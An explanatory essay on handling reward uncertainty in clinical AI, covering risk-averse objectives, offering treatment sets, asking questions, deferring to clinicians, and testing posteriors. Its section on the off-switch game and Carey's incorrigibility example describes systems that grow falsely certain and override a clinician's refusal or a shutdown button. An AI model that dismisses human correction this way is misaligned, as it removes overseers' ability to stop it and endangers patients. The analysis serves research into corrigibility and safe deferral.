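After the system has learned from ten past patients, treating the new patient with the anticoagulant has an expected value of −0.033, so withholding it is better on average. That is enough to decide only if the system is risk-neutral, must decide now and has nobody to consult. A hospital can instead have the system guard against bad cases, offer several treatments, ask a question first, or pass the decision to a clinician. All four options have drawbacks, and a system that acts on its uncertainty isn't obviously safer than one that ignores it.

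### Guarding against the worst cases

A risk-averse system emphasizes the reward functions under which a treatment does badly. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen worst fraction of the possibilities. Treating the new patient is worth −0.50 if *w* is 8, which has a probability of 0.28, so the CVaR of treating over the worst 28% of the posterior is −0.50. Not treating is worth 0 for every value of *w*.

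If the chosen fraction is larger than the probability of the worst candidate, the next-worst candidate supplies the remaining probability. Over the worst half of the posterior, the average value of treating is (0.28 × −0.50 + 0.22 × 0.10) / 0.50 = −0.236. The table compares this posterior with the one from 100 past patients, 90 of whom were treated.

| Worst fraction averaged | Value of treating, 10 past patients | Value of treating, 100 past patients |
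|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary average) | −0.033 | 0.109 |
| 50% | −0.236 | 0.056 |
| 28% | −0.50 | 0.021 |
| 3% | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With records from 100 past patients, treatment has a 96% chance of being the better choice for the new patient. A system that averages over the worst 28% of possibilities treats the patient, but one that averages over the worst 3% does not. The records can't show which fraction is right. The system estimates that withholding the drug from 100 such patients would do as much harm on average as 11 serious clots.

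Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two concerns in one objective:

λ × (average over the posterior) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

At λ = 1 the system is risk-neutral, which is the same as planning with the posterior mean, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. With 100 past patients and the worst cases defined as the worst 3%, it treats the new patient only if λ is above about 0.82.

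They chose CVaR over value at risk, an older measure that gives the result at the edge of the worst fraction. For the worst 30% of the ten-patient posterior, the value at risk of treating is 0.10, because the result at that edge comes from *w* = 2. It would still be 0.10 even if the result under *w* = 8 were −50. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also computationally intractable in general.

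For a posterior made up of separate samples, Brown and colleagues use a formula for CVaR that works for any distribution. If *X* is the result and *f* is the worst fraction (they write 1 − α),

CVaR = the largest value, over all numbers σ, of σ − (average of max(σ − *X*, 0)) / *f*

With *f* = 0.28 and σ = 0.10, *X* falls short of σ only when *w* is 8, by 0.60, so the formula gives 0.10 − (0.28 × 0.60) / 0.28 = −0.50. The software describes a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and treatment, which makes the whole objective a linear program. Standard software solves linear programs efficiently, and problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

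The method needs a posterior, a list of states and known transition probabilities. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends it to continuous states and actions, which would suit blood pressures and doses better.

The original experiments were deliberately small. In the first, a factory had to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement was expensive, while doing nothing was usually cheap but occasionally extremely expensive. The software drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and evaluated the worst 1%. At λ = 1, the resulting policy never replaced any parts. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes replaced them in two of the younger groups. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while raising the average cost only slightly. The cautious policies made some of these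 choices at random, which a hospital might find hard to defend outside a trial.

In the second experiment, an agent saw one demonstration on a board of white and red squares. The demonstrator avoided red, but the demonstration didn't show how bad red was. Brown and colleagues also tried scoring a policy by its advantage over the demonstrator. With this score, the most cautious agent (λ = 0) avoided red squares completely, and as λ rose, the agent began to take a shortcut through them. When they scored the policy's own total reward instead, even the most cautious agent crossed one red square, because white squares might be penalized too and the shortcut crossed fewer white squares.

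Both versions did better than two earlier methods, but the researchers judged all the policies on samples from the posterior itself. The experiment therefore shows that the method protects against the reward functions in the posterior, but not what happens when the posterior is wrong. Neither experiment was medical, and Brown and colleagues say the method does not guarantee safety.

### Caution is not neutral

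Many earlier methods plan for the single worst reward function that they haven't ruled out. Brown and colleagues warn that this can make a system so cautious that a driverless car would never join a busy road. In medicine, one implausible candidate can make a system too cautious to treat. Suppose the analyst adds *w* = 20 to the three weights, with the same prior probability. Its posterior probability after ten patients is about 1 in 18,000, because doctors with that weight would have withheld the drug from most of them. But treating even a past patient is worth −0.10 if *w* is 20, so a strict worst-case rule would withhold the drug from every such patient. CVaR over the worst 28% is about 0.14 for these patients, so a system using it would treat them.

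A less obvious difficulty with CVaR is that the cautious choice depends on the reference point. The calculations so far compared each option with not treating. Suppose instead that hospitals normally treat patients like the new one, and that the system scores each option by its advantage over usual care. Treating now scores 0, and withholding the drug scores −0.20, −0.10 or +0.50, depending on *w*. Over the worst 28% of the posterior, withholding averages −0.20, so the system recommends treating. With the same posterior and degree of risk aversion, it previously recommended withholding the drug.

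Scoring against usual care builds in a preference for it, which may be reasonable where usual care is good. In the anticoagulant example, the patient can be harmed by a bleed if treated or by a clot if not. Not treating can seem "safe" because the drug would cause the bleed but not the clot. A hospital that wants a risk-averse system has to decide which harms count as risks, because no rule for handling the posterior can determine that.

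### Offering more than one treatment

When different reasonable aims favor different treatments, a system can offer all of those treatments. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) presents a method for doing this with two treatments and two outcomes, such as symptoms and side effects. For each outcome, clinicians state the smallest difference that would make them change a patient's treatment. The software recommends a single treatment if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it offers both.

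Suppose that difference is 0.05 for both clots and bleeds. For the past patients, the anticoagulant prevents 0.30 clots and causes 0.02 bleeds, so the software recommends only the anticoagulant. For the new patient, it causes 0.10 bleeds, so the software offers both options. This calculation uses neither *w* nor β, so a wrong choice model can't affect it.

A version for posteriors could offer every treatment that has at least a 5% chance of being best. After ten past patients it would offer both options, and after 100 it would offer only the anticoagulant, since not treating then has a 4% chance of being best. This rule is simple, but it does not account for how much is at stake. It would drop an option with a 4% chance of being best whether that option could prevent a disaster or only a headache.

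Offering a set of treatments helps only if someone can choose well from it. Laber and colleagues simulated clinicians who chose the best treatment from the set 75% of the time, and compared them with rules that combined two outcomes using a fixed weight. When the outcomes conflicted for few patients, the fixed weights did well unless they were far from what patients wanted. When conflicts were common, a slightly wrong weight could do nearly as badly as always choosing the worst treatment in the set. The simulated clinicians' results were much steadier, but the comparison depends on the assumed 75%.

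The sets also helped by removing bad options. In the simulation where 80% of patients had one clearly best treatment, someone who always picked the worst treatment in the set still did better than a clinician who chose from all the treatments and was right 75% of the time.

Laber and colleagues also analysed CATIE, a large American trial of drugs for schizophrenia. One part covered 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. Compared with the alternatives, olanzapine improved symptoms by about 6.5 percentile points and worsened body mass index by about 8. Both differences exceeded the threshold of 5, so the software offered both options to every patient. In another part, with 56 patients whose first drug hadn't worked, clozapine improved symptoms by about 19 points with little effect on weight. The software recommended only clozapine for most patients, but offered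 both options to roughly the leanest quarter, for whom it predicted more weight gain. That dividing line is uncertain, because the estimated difference between lean and heavy patients had a p-value of 0.27.

The set of treatments a system keeps can grow when treatment has several stages, because the best treatment now may depend on which one people choose later. For the first stage of CATIE, the software enumerated 61,659 possible rules for the second stage and kept every first treatment that was justified under at least one of them. For the paper's example patient history, both options remained.

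A set that contains every treatment gives a clinician little help in choosing one. Laber and colleagues describe earlier work by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy that calculates the best treatment for every possible trade-off between outcomes, which shows which preferences would support each treatment. For the new anticoagulant patient, the result would be a rule to treat if a bleed is less than three times as bad as a clot, which is a judgment a patient can make.

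### Asking before deciding

If the system could learn *w* before deciding, it would treat the new patient under *w* = 1 or 2 and not under *w* = 8. On average that is worth

0.347 × 0.20 + 0.373 × 0.10 + 0.280 × 0 = 0.107

The best immediate choice is not to treat, which has a value of 0. Learning *w* before deciding raises the expected value by 0.107. The calculation assumes that the posterior is right and that the answer reveals *w* exactly.

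Real answers are less informative. Patients agree with the earlier statement "I would rather risk a clot than a bleed" 20%, 40% or 90% of the time, depending on how they weigh bleeds against clots. The new patient has a 53% chance of disagreeing, in which case treating is worth 0.121. If the patient agrees, the system withholds the drug. Asking the question is therefore worth 0.53 × 0.121, or 0.064. If half of all patients agree with anything they read, and the analyst allows for that, the question's value falls to 0.032.

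With 100 past patients, the same question has no value, because the system would treat regardless of the answer. Treating has a value of 0.109 before the patient answers and still about 0.06 if the patient agrees. A question has value only if some possible answer would change the decision. This is a better test than how uncertain the system is, because the width of the posterior doesn't determine whether the uncertainty matters for a particular patient.

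Waiting for an answer can harm the patient, depending on what happens in the meantime. With ten past patients, the system would withhold the drug if it decided now, so waiting does no harm by comparison, and the question only needs to be worth the time it takes. With 100 past patients, the system would treat now, so waiting can lose the patient some of the benefit. Learning *w* exactly would raise the value from 0.109 to 0.127, so it is better to treat first if the delay reduces the value of treatment by more than about 14%. A patient with septic shock may lose that much while somebody looks for a relative to ask, but a patient choosing a long-term drug in a clinic probably won't.

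Clinicians already gather information in this way, though mostly about treatment effects. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied how they use AI information when deciding on fluids and vasopressors. They often gave a small amount of fluid to see what happened instead of saying they were unsure. One said, "response to treatment is diagnostic information." A trial dose can show whether a patient's blood pressure responds, but not how that patient would weigh a bleed against a clot. A system therefore has to distinguish uncertainty about effects from uncertainty about preferences before it can suggest a useful next step.

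### Passing the decision to a clinician

Deferral means that the system withholds its recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. The basic argument for it comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or block it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The paper proves that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

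In the anticoagulant example, the system can treat, not treat, or propose treatment and wait for a doctor. A perfect doctor who knew *w* for this patient would approve the drug if *w* were 1 or 2 and refuse it if *w* were 8, so waiting is worth 0.107, the same as learning *w*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

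Doctors aren't perfect, so a deferral rule needs to allow for their mistakes and their time:

defer if (average of P(doctor approves) × value of treating) − (value of the system's best immediate choice) > cost of the doctor's time

The left-hand side is the robot's incentive to wait in the off-switch game. Suppose the doctor knows what the patient wants and decides according to the Boltzmann model with β = 10. After ten past patients, deferring gains 0.087. If the doctor could otherwise prevent one serious clot in the time 20 reviews take, each review forgoes 0.05, so the system should defer. After 100 past patients, deferring loses 0.007 even before counting the doctor's time. The doctor would prevent nearly all the harm if *w* = 8, but that value is now unlikely, and she would sometimes refuse the drug when it would help.

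Uncertainty about the objective is a reason to accept correction only if the person correcting the system is reliable enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to other beliefs and other kinds of human error, and describes a similar trade-off. A system that is certain about people's aims and expects them to make mistakes has less reason to wait for their input, but one that is too uncertain keeps stopping to ask.

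Frequent deferral can also make the doctor less reliable. If a system refers 200 patients a week and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. If doctors respond by skimming, and β falls from 10 to 2, the gain from deferring after ten past patients drops from 0.087 to 0.024, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for deferring. The deferral threshold can't be set one patient at a time, because each referral affects how carefully doctors review the others.

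In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it more uncertain than the evidence justified, which might seem safer, led it to defer more but made it less useful. The loss in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, so software that selects among 25 doses for sepsis would presumably lose more than software that makes a yes-or-no decision.

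### What the clinician needs to be shown

The off-switch result also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that asking first isn't always best, even with a perfectly rational human. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of an operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Running the code is worth 3 or 5 if the versions match. If they don't, it is worth −1 for the older code and −5 for the newer code. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best average result is 1. If it asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, the average is 1.75.

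Garber and colleagues prove that if the system can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. Partial communication is less dependable, and sometimes the best policy is then for the system to defer less often. A clinician who receives only "uncertain, please review" is responsible for the decision but doesn't have the system's information.

For the anticoagulant patient, a useful display might contain four things:

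- The drug would prevent 0.30 clots and cause 0.10 bleeds.
- Treating is better if a bleed is less than three times as bad as a clot.
- Past decisions give a 72% chance that it is, based on ten patients whose bleeding risk was only 0.02.
- Nobody has yet asked this patient.

The second line matters most, because it turns a distribution over reward functions into a question the clinician can ask the patient. A graph of the posterior would contain more information but probably be less useful. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of 16 healthcare professionals in a hospital, participants widely misread graphs of prediction intervals, looking at the peak or trough instead of the width. Even those who broadly understood the graphs had trouble planning with them. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, recommends tying uncertainty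 to the thresholds at which a clinical decision changes. It warns that clinicians may ignore complicated displays and treat the output as simply right or wrong.

Clinicians also want different things from a system depending on why it is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto*, a 2026 survey on AI prescribing, described two cases without naming the type of uncertainty. When the outcome was inherently unpredictable, 71.0% of clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. When the system lacked knowledge, 36.9% preferred the summary and 46.9% wanted the system to abstain. The survey measured stated preferences, which may differ from what would help clinicians.

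Uncertainty about *w* doesn't fit neatly into either case. The system lacks knowledge, which made abstention more popular in the survey, but it can describe exactly how the answer depends on *w*. That seems a good reason to show the competing options and the values that would justify each.

### Does displayed uncertainty improve decisions?

The closest studies concern uncertainty about predictions rather than reward functions. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a randomised trial in which American pharmacists each checked 100 mock prescriptions with help from software and 100 without it, between January and May 2023. The software showed one group how certain it was, but not the other. Thirty pharmacists finished, 15 in each group. According to *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions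 with Pharmacists*, the software that showed its certainty led to faster decisions and protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong medication. The other version slowed them down, and its bad advice made them less accurate.

This is encouraging, but whether a bottle contains the right drug is a question with a correct answer, and the software's certainty can indicate whether it has found that answer. A choice between the risk of clots and the risk of bleeds depends on what the patient wants, and a clinician can't check a stated certainty of 72% by looking more closely at the patient's chart.

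Another experiment measured nine physicians' trust in software that outlines spinal tuberculosis on scans, using 270 assessments. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports that showing the software's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Among resident physicians, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still notice bad outlines, because a display that made people comfortable with a posterior concentrated on the wrong answer would also raise trust and shorten reviews.

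*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* is closer to the treatment decisions discussed here. For one patient, the software rated the need for vasopressors as about even, and moderate scores like this one helped clinicians decide to gather more information first. When the software indicated that giving neither fluids nor vasopressors was best, many clinicians disagreed, so they evidently didn't regard withholding both as a safe default.

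Clinicians must also notice a system's mistakes to correct them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. The experiments were simpler than practice, with two possible actions and little information about each patient. Participants probably assumed that the system had already been validated, and hospital staff may well assume the same about software their employer has bought. If they do, the β in the deferral rule should be lower for decisions they make after seeing a recommendation than for those they make alone.

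The experiments give some reason to show uncertainty about predictions. They provide no direct evidence about showing uncertainty over reward functions, which clinicians may find harder to judge. There is at least demand for software that can indicate when it is uncertain. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians complained that AI always produces an answer, even in cases where they would remain unsure.

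### When the system has no doubt left

Uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer to a human only while it lasts, and a misspecified model can make the system certain when it shouldn't be. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection to the off-switch result, which comes from a game based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In the paper's example, a system must choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty system then calculates that the second action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human recommends, even though the action is really worth −50 when θ is 1.

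This happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average, which outweighs anything the human could gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty system calculates that obeying it would be worse under both values of θ. Carey writes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem with a trivial change to the example.

The anticoagulant records show how this could happen without any programming error. After 10,000 past patients and with the wrong β, the system puts almost all the probability on *w* = 1, although the true weight is 8. It calculates that deferring to a doctor would lose 0.024, because she might wrongly refuse a drug it estimates is worth 0.20. If she does refuse, the system can treat her refusal as evidence, since it is about eight times as probable under *w* = 8 as under *w* = 1. But the odds against *w* = 8 are already more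 than 10^350 to 1, so the system concludes that she has made a mistake, even though the drug would actually have been worth −0.50.

A system could test its model before relying on it. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the system follows human instructions for a while, checks how well its model predicted them, and defers permanently if the predictions were poor. He objects that the check can fail when the model cannot represent the relevant difference. The anticoagulant system would pass this check on its past patients even though its β is wrong.

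*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain system might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The second reason applies to any hospital where a doctor's refusal could reflect a protocol or a shortage rather than the patient's interests.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out misspecification, so they and Carey disagree mainly about how much to rely on uncertainty. Carey wants a small, separately verified module that obeys a shutdown command whatever the rest of the system calculates. In his example, hard-coding obedience raises the best achievable average to 0.9, but the benefit disappears if the system can bypass the button.

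When software only advises, requiring a clinician to sign every prescription does much to protect patients from its mistakes, because the system has no other way to give a drug. But this protection depends on the clinician reviewing each case closely, and a system with a confidently wrong posterior would stop flagging the cases that most need attention. A hospital could therefore add a referral rule that doesn't use the posterior, such as referring to a doctor every patient whose bleeding risk is outside the range in the records. The rule would refer some patients for whom the system's advice was right, but it would also refer the new patient, whose risk is 0.10 against 0.02 in the records, whether the system had seen ten past patients or 10,000.

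## How can reward uncertainty be tested in medicine?

The anticoagulant system gives a 72% chance that a bleed is less than three times as bad as a clot. Rain forecasts can be checked against the weather, but no hospital database contains the data needed to check this estimate. MIMIC-III, for example, records drugs, measurements and deaths, but not how good or bad anyone considered them.

Researchers have to compare the posterior with something else, such as clinicians' decisions, simulated doctors whose reward function the researchers chose, or patients' answers. The easiest of these tests provide little evidence about whether the uncertainty is right.

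### Matching past decisions

Chan and van der Schaar judged their method on MIMIC-III by action matching, the share of recorded clinician decisions that a policy reproduces, because the data contain no reward to compare with. On the ventilation task, they also measured how well seven methods ranked ventilated patients above the others, and the scores ran from 0.904 to 0.920, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the seven methods copied clinicians without inferring any reward, so a good score is weak evidence that an inferred reward is right. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that their inferred weights and equal weights matched almost the same share of decisions.

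With a weight of 1, 2 or 8 on bleeding, treatment is the better choice for every past patient in the anticoagulant records, so all three weights match 94.3% of the decisions. A weight of −100, which counts bleeding as a benefit, also matches 94.3%. The choice of weight changes the recommendation only for the new patient, who isn't in the records.

A system that matches doctors' decisions more often can also give worse advice. Doctors with *w* = 8 and β = 10 treat 80.2% of the past patients, although treatment is better for all of them by the doctors' own values. A system that had the same values and made no mistakes would treat everyone, and so match only 80.2% of the doctors' decisions. To match more, it would have to predict which patients the doctors wrongly left untreated and advise against treating them too.

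Scoring the probabilities a model gives to new decisions is a somewhat better test. With a treatment rate of 94.3% and β = 10, the average log-probability of a decision is −0.22 for *w* = 1 and −0.30 for *w* = 8. But *w* = 8 with β = 20 also scores −0.22, so this test can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

### Expected value difference in simulators

In a simulator, researchers choose the true reward function and can calculate how much a wrong one would cost. The usual measure is expected value difference (EVD), which Mandyam and colleagues define as

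EVD = V(π\*, R\*) − V(π_R, R\*)

Here R\* is the true reward function, π\* is the best policy for it, and π_R is the best policy for a reward function R drawn from the posterior. V is the expected total reward, calculated with R\* in both terms. If the true weight on bleeding is 8 and the system draws 1, it treats the new patient, so the EVD is 0 − (−0.50) = 0.50. If it draws 8, the EVD is 0.

EVD is a sensible measure of advice because it ignores errors that don't change any decision. Mandyam and colleagues also interpret a low EVD as a sign that the posterior has concentrated near the true reward function. Concentration is different from calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. A well-calibrated posterior should often be wide when there are few records.

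Suppose a simulator generates many hospitals, with the three weights equally common and β = 10, and a researcher keeps those where doctors treated nine of ten past patients. Of these hospitals, 34.7% have a true weight of 1, 37.3% have a weight of 2 and 28.0% have a weight of 8, exactly matching the system's posterior. Drawing weights from this posterior gives an average EVD of 0.131 for the new patient. If the system were instead certain that *w* is 8, it would be wrong about the weight in 72% of the hospitals, yet its average EVD would fall to 0.107, because never treating loses less value on average than acting on a random draw.

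Using the best policy for the whole posterior would also give 0.107. A correct posterior and a badly wrong one would then score equally well on EVD.

### Counting how often the intervals are right

A coverage test checks the stated uncertainty. A researcher draws a weight on bleeding from the prior, simulates a hospital's records with it, runs the inference, and notes whether the 90% interval contains the weight. If the researcher repeats this for 200 simulated hospitals, drawing a new weight each time, about 180 of the intervals should contain the weight used. The standard deviation of that count is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4. A count of 176 would be unremarkable, but 150 would show that the intervals are too narrow.

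In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 100 random boards of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. They compared the sampler ValueWalk with two faster approximations, AVRIL and their new method, QVIRL. Unlike AVRIL, QVIRL keeps a distribution over Q-values, including how they vary together. The last column shows the true reward each method's policy earned, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

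| Method | 90% intervals containing the true reward | 90% intervals containing the expert's action probability | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward about half the time. Its results also depended heavily on λ, the setting that ties its rewards to its Q-values. The posterior went back to the prior when λ was too low and shrank towards a single estimate when λ was too high. The researchers chose λ by comparing AVRIL with ValueWalk's posterior on separate boards, which they say gave AVRIL an extra advantage. A hospital using AVRIL because sampling is too slow would have no such posterior for choosing λ.

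A posterior with good coverage at 90% can still be wrong at the extremes. The researchers also had QVIRL choose policies for the worst 10% of its posterior, then evaluated them under ValueWalk's posterior. The average return fell from 106 to 90, while the return in the worst 10% of cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7. With ValueWalk's own posterior, the same approach reduced the average less, from 112 to 108, and raised the return in the worst cases from 59.9 to 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. If a system is meant to guard against rare, very bad reward functions, the tails of its posterior therefore need to be tested too.

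A posterior can also pass a coverage test without using any information from the data. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) points out that the prior is itself calibrated in this sense. An anticoagulant system that ignored its records and always gave each weight a probability of one third would be right as often as its probabilities implied. Coverage tests should therefore be paired with a measure of how informative the posterior is, such as the probability it gives to the true reward.

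### Checking the computation

Coverage at one level can hide errors at others. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a more complete check:

1. Draw a true weight from the prior.
2. Simulate records from it.
3. Run the inference and draw, say, 99 weights from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the true weight.
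5. Repeat with new true weights, and plot the counts.

If the computation is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the plot is flat apart from random variation. With 200 simulated hospitals and ten bars, each bar should hold about 20 counts, and nearly all should hold between roughly 10 and 32. Too many counts at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow on average, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope means the posteriors tend to be too high or too low.

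Testing whether uncertainty estimates are correct takes more than one simulated hospital. A correct 90% interval misses the true value in a tenth of cases, while a faulty program that produces enormous intervals hardly ever misses. Mandyam and colleagues show a posterior for one setting of their sepsis simulator that peaks at the true weights. This suggests the posterior is in the right place, but it can't show whether its width is right.

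This check can miss errors. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Posterior SBC* that errors in opposite directions can cancel when the plot combines results from across the prior. An error confined to a small region can also go unnoticed, even if a particular hospital's records point to that region. They propose drawing the true values from the posterior given the actual records, simulating more records from each value, and repeating the inference with the actual and simulated records together. If the computation works, the drawn values should again be equally likely to fall anywhere among the new posterior samples.

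Säilynoja and colleagues also describe a way to catch a program that ignores its data. The researcher ranks the probability of the simulated records under each weight, instead of ranking the weights. If the posterior is just the prior, the plot is then no longer flat.

Talts and colleagues stress that a perfect result in simulation-based calibration shows only that the computation is correct. The simulated doctors follow the choice model that the inference assumes, so the anticoagulant system with β fixed at 10 would pass even though the real doctors have a β of 20.

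### Simulating doctors who break the assumptions

A researcher can test the choice model by simulating doctors who don't follow it and leaving the system unchanged. Suppose the system assumes β = 10 and again gives the three weights equal prior probability. Given that doctors treated nine of ten past patients, it calculates a 72% chance that treating the new patient is better. The table shows how often treating the new patient is better when the simulated doctors have other values of β.

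| Doctors' true β | Chance stated by the system | How often treating is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 85% |
| 10 | 72% | 72% |
| 20 | 72% | 21% |

The last row shows a serious failure, which occurs with only ten patients, while the posterior still appears suitably uncertain. The same design works with simulated doctors who follow protocols, face bed shortages or use information that the system lacks. It can't show which simulated hospital resembles the real one, so the researcher needs evidence for that from the records or the staff.

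Researchers can look for such evidence in the real records with a posterior predictive check. They simulate new decisions from the posterior and compare some feature of them with the actual decisions. The overall treatment rate is a poor feature to compare, because the inference has already fitted it. Säilynoja and colleagues warn that these checks use the data twice and can therefore be too optimistic.

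A better feature to check is one the model could easily get wrong. Suppose a protocol raised the hospital's overall treatment rate to 94.3%, but one ward had no protocol and treated 160 of its 200 patients. A model with one weight and one β for everyone predicts about 189 treated patients in that ward, with a standard deviation of about 3. The difference is almost nine standard deviations, so the model is wrong about at least one group of decisions. The check doesn't show whether the ward has different aims, less reliable doctors or no protocol, so someone has to find out by asking.

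Some wrong assumptions cannot be detected this way, because different combinations of *w* and β predict identical decisions. The remaining safeguard is to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, values of β and choice models, and report which conclusions change.

The rewards that van der Laan and colleagues estimated from the survey data on illness and work changed with the assumed discount factor. However, the extra effect of combining a doctor's visit with a day at home hardly changed. It was −0.23, −0.23 and −0.21 with discount factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and all three intervals included zero. A hospital could test treatment advice in the same way by repeating its analysis with different discount factors and marking each recommendation that changes.

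### Estimating results from past care

None of these tests estimates what would happen to patients. Off-policy evaluation tries to do so by estimating a new policy's results from records of patients treated under another policy, usually the clinicians' own. Riachi and colleagues explain the basic method, importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the new policy:

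estimated value = average over patients of [product over decisions of P_new(*a* | *s*) / P_clinicians(*a* | *s*)] × total discounted reward

Suppose clinicians gave a drug to 20% of similar patients and the new policy always gives it. For a single decision, each patient who received the drug counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 patients, and the others count as zero. The weighted average outcome then estimates what would have happened if everyone had received the drug, provided the records include everything that influenced both the treatment choice and the outcome.

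The ratios multiply across decisions, so when there are many decisions, only a few patients have much influence. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* used hourly steps for its 14,012 patients. If clinicians had a 90% chance of agreeing with a new policy each hour, independently of other hours, only about 7 of those patients would have received treatment that matched the policy for 72 hours. If the chance were 50%, there would probably be none after a single day. The policies that differ most from usual care therefore have the least evidence behind them, even though they might improve on it most.

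Even when many patients have nonzero weight, one patient can dominate the estimate. Suppose 99 patients each have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 4. A report on such an estimate should state both the effective sample size and the number of patients.

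Riachi and colleagues describe several remedies. Rescaling the weights reduces the noise but adds some bias. Direct methods predict the results with a model of patients or of Q-values, and their estimates are steadier but can be wrong for unfamiliar treatments. Doubly robust methods correct a model's prediction with the weighted records, but they still depend on the effective sample size. None of these methods can account for a cause that is missing from the records.

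Reward uncertainty adds another difficulty, because calculating the total reward in the formula requires a reward function. For patients like the new one, treatment would appear beneficial with *w* = 2 and harmful with *w* = 8, even if the evaluation estimated the clots and bleeds perfectly.

The researcher should evaluate the policy under each reward function sampled from the posterior, with all the rewards on a common scale. Importance sampling needs little extra computation for this, because the weights on patients depend on the policies and stay the same when the reward changes. Direct and doubly robust methods need new value estimates for each reward. The results form a distribution for the policy's value, and each estimate in it also has sampling error.

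Evaluating a policy only on the reward used to train it is partly circular, since the policy was built to score well on that reward. Roggeveen and colleagues avoided this by testing their ventilator policies under six weightings, ranging from 0.25 to 8. They set these weightings by hand, so doing well under all six means a policy has passed a stress test, but it doesn't give a probability that the policy is good.

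Choosing among many policies can also inflate the estimated value of the one chosen. Riachi and colleagues describe how Komorowski and colleagues learned a sepsis policy for each of 500 ways of grouping patients, then chose the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. This is more careful than choosing the highest estimate, but if 500 equally good policies had independent errors of the same size, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors too high, and its lower bound would still be above the true value. The real effect would be smaller because the policies share patient records, so their errors are not independent. Testing the chosen policy on new patients removes this bias.

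### Clinicians and patients as judges

One ventilator policy that Roggeveen and colleagues examined was in the top tenth by estimated value and had only positive results in both rounds of evaluation. When they inspected it, they found a bias against one particular combination of moderately high pressure and very high oxygen, which they thought could disqualify the policy from clinical use. The inspection relied on clinical knowledge and took a lot of work, but they consider it essential.

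In a blinded review, clinicians judge two plans for the same patient, one from the system and one from the patient's actual care, without knowing which is which. This prevents them from favouring a plan because a colleague or a computer wrote it, although an unusual dose may reveal the source. Reviewers should also not know the patient's outcome, because a death can make a reasonable plan look careless.

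A random sample of patients is inefficient for testing reward uncertainty. If the sampled reward functions disagree about 5% of patients, only about five of 100 randomly chosen cases will test the uncertainty. It is better to oversample the disputed cases and correct for the oversampling when calculating overall error rates. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes that appear in the records, so their approval can't show that a community's aims are right.

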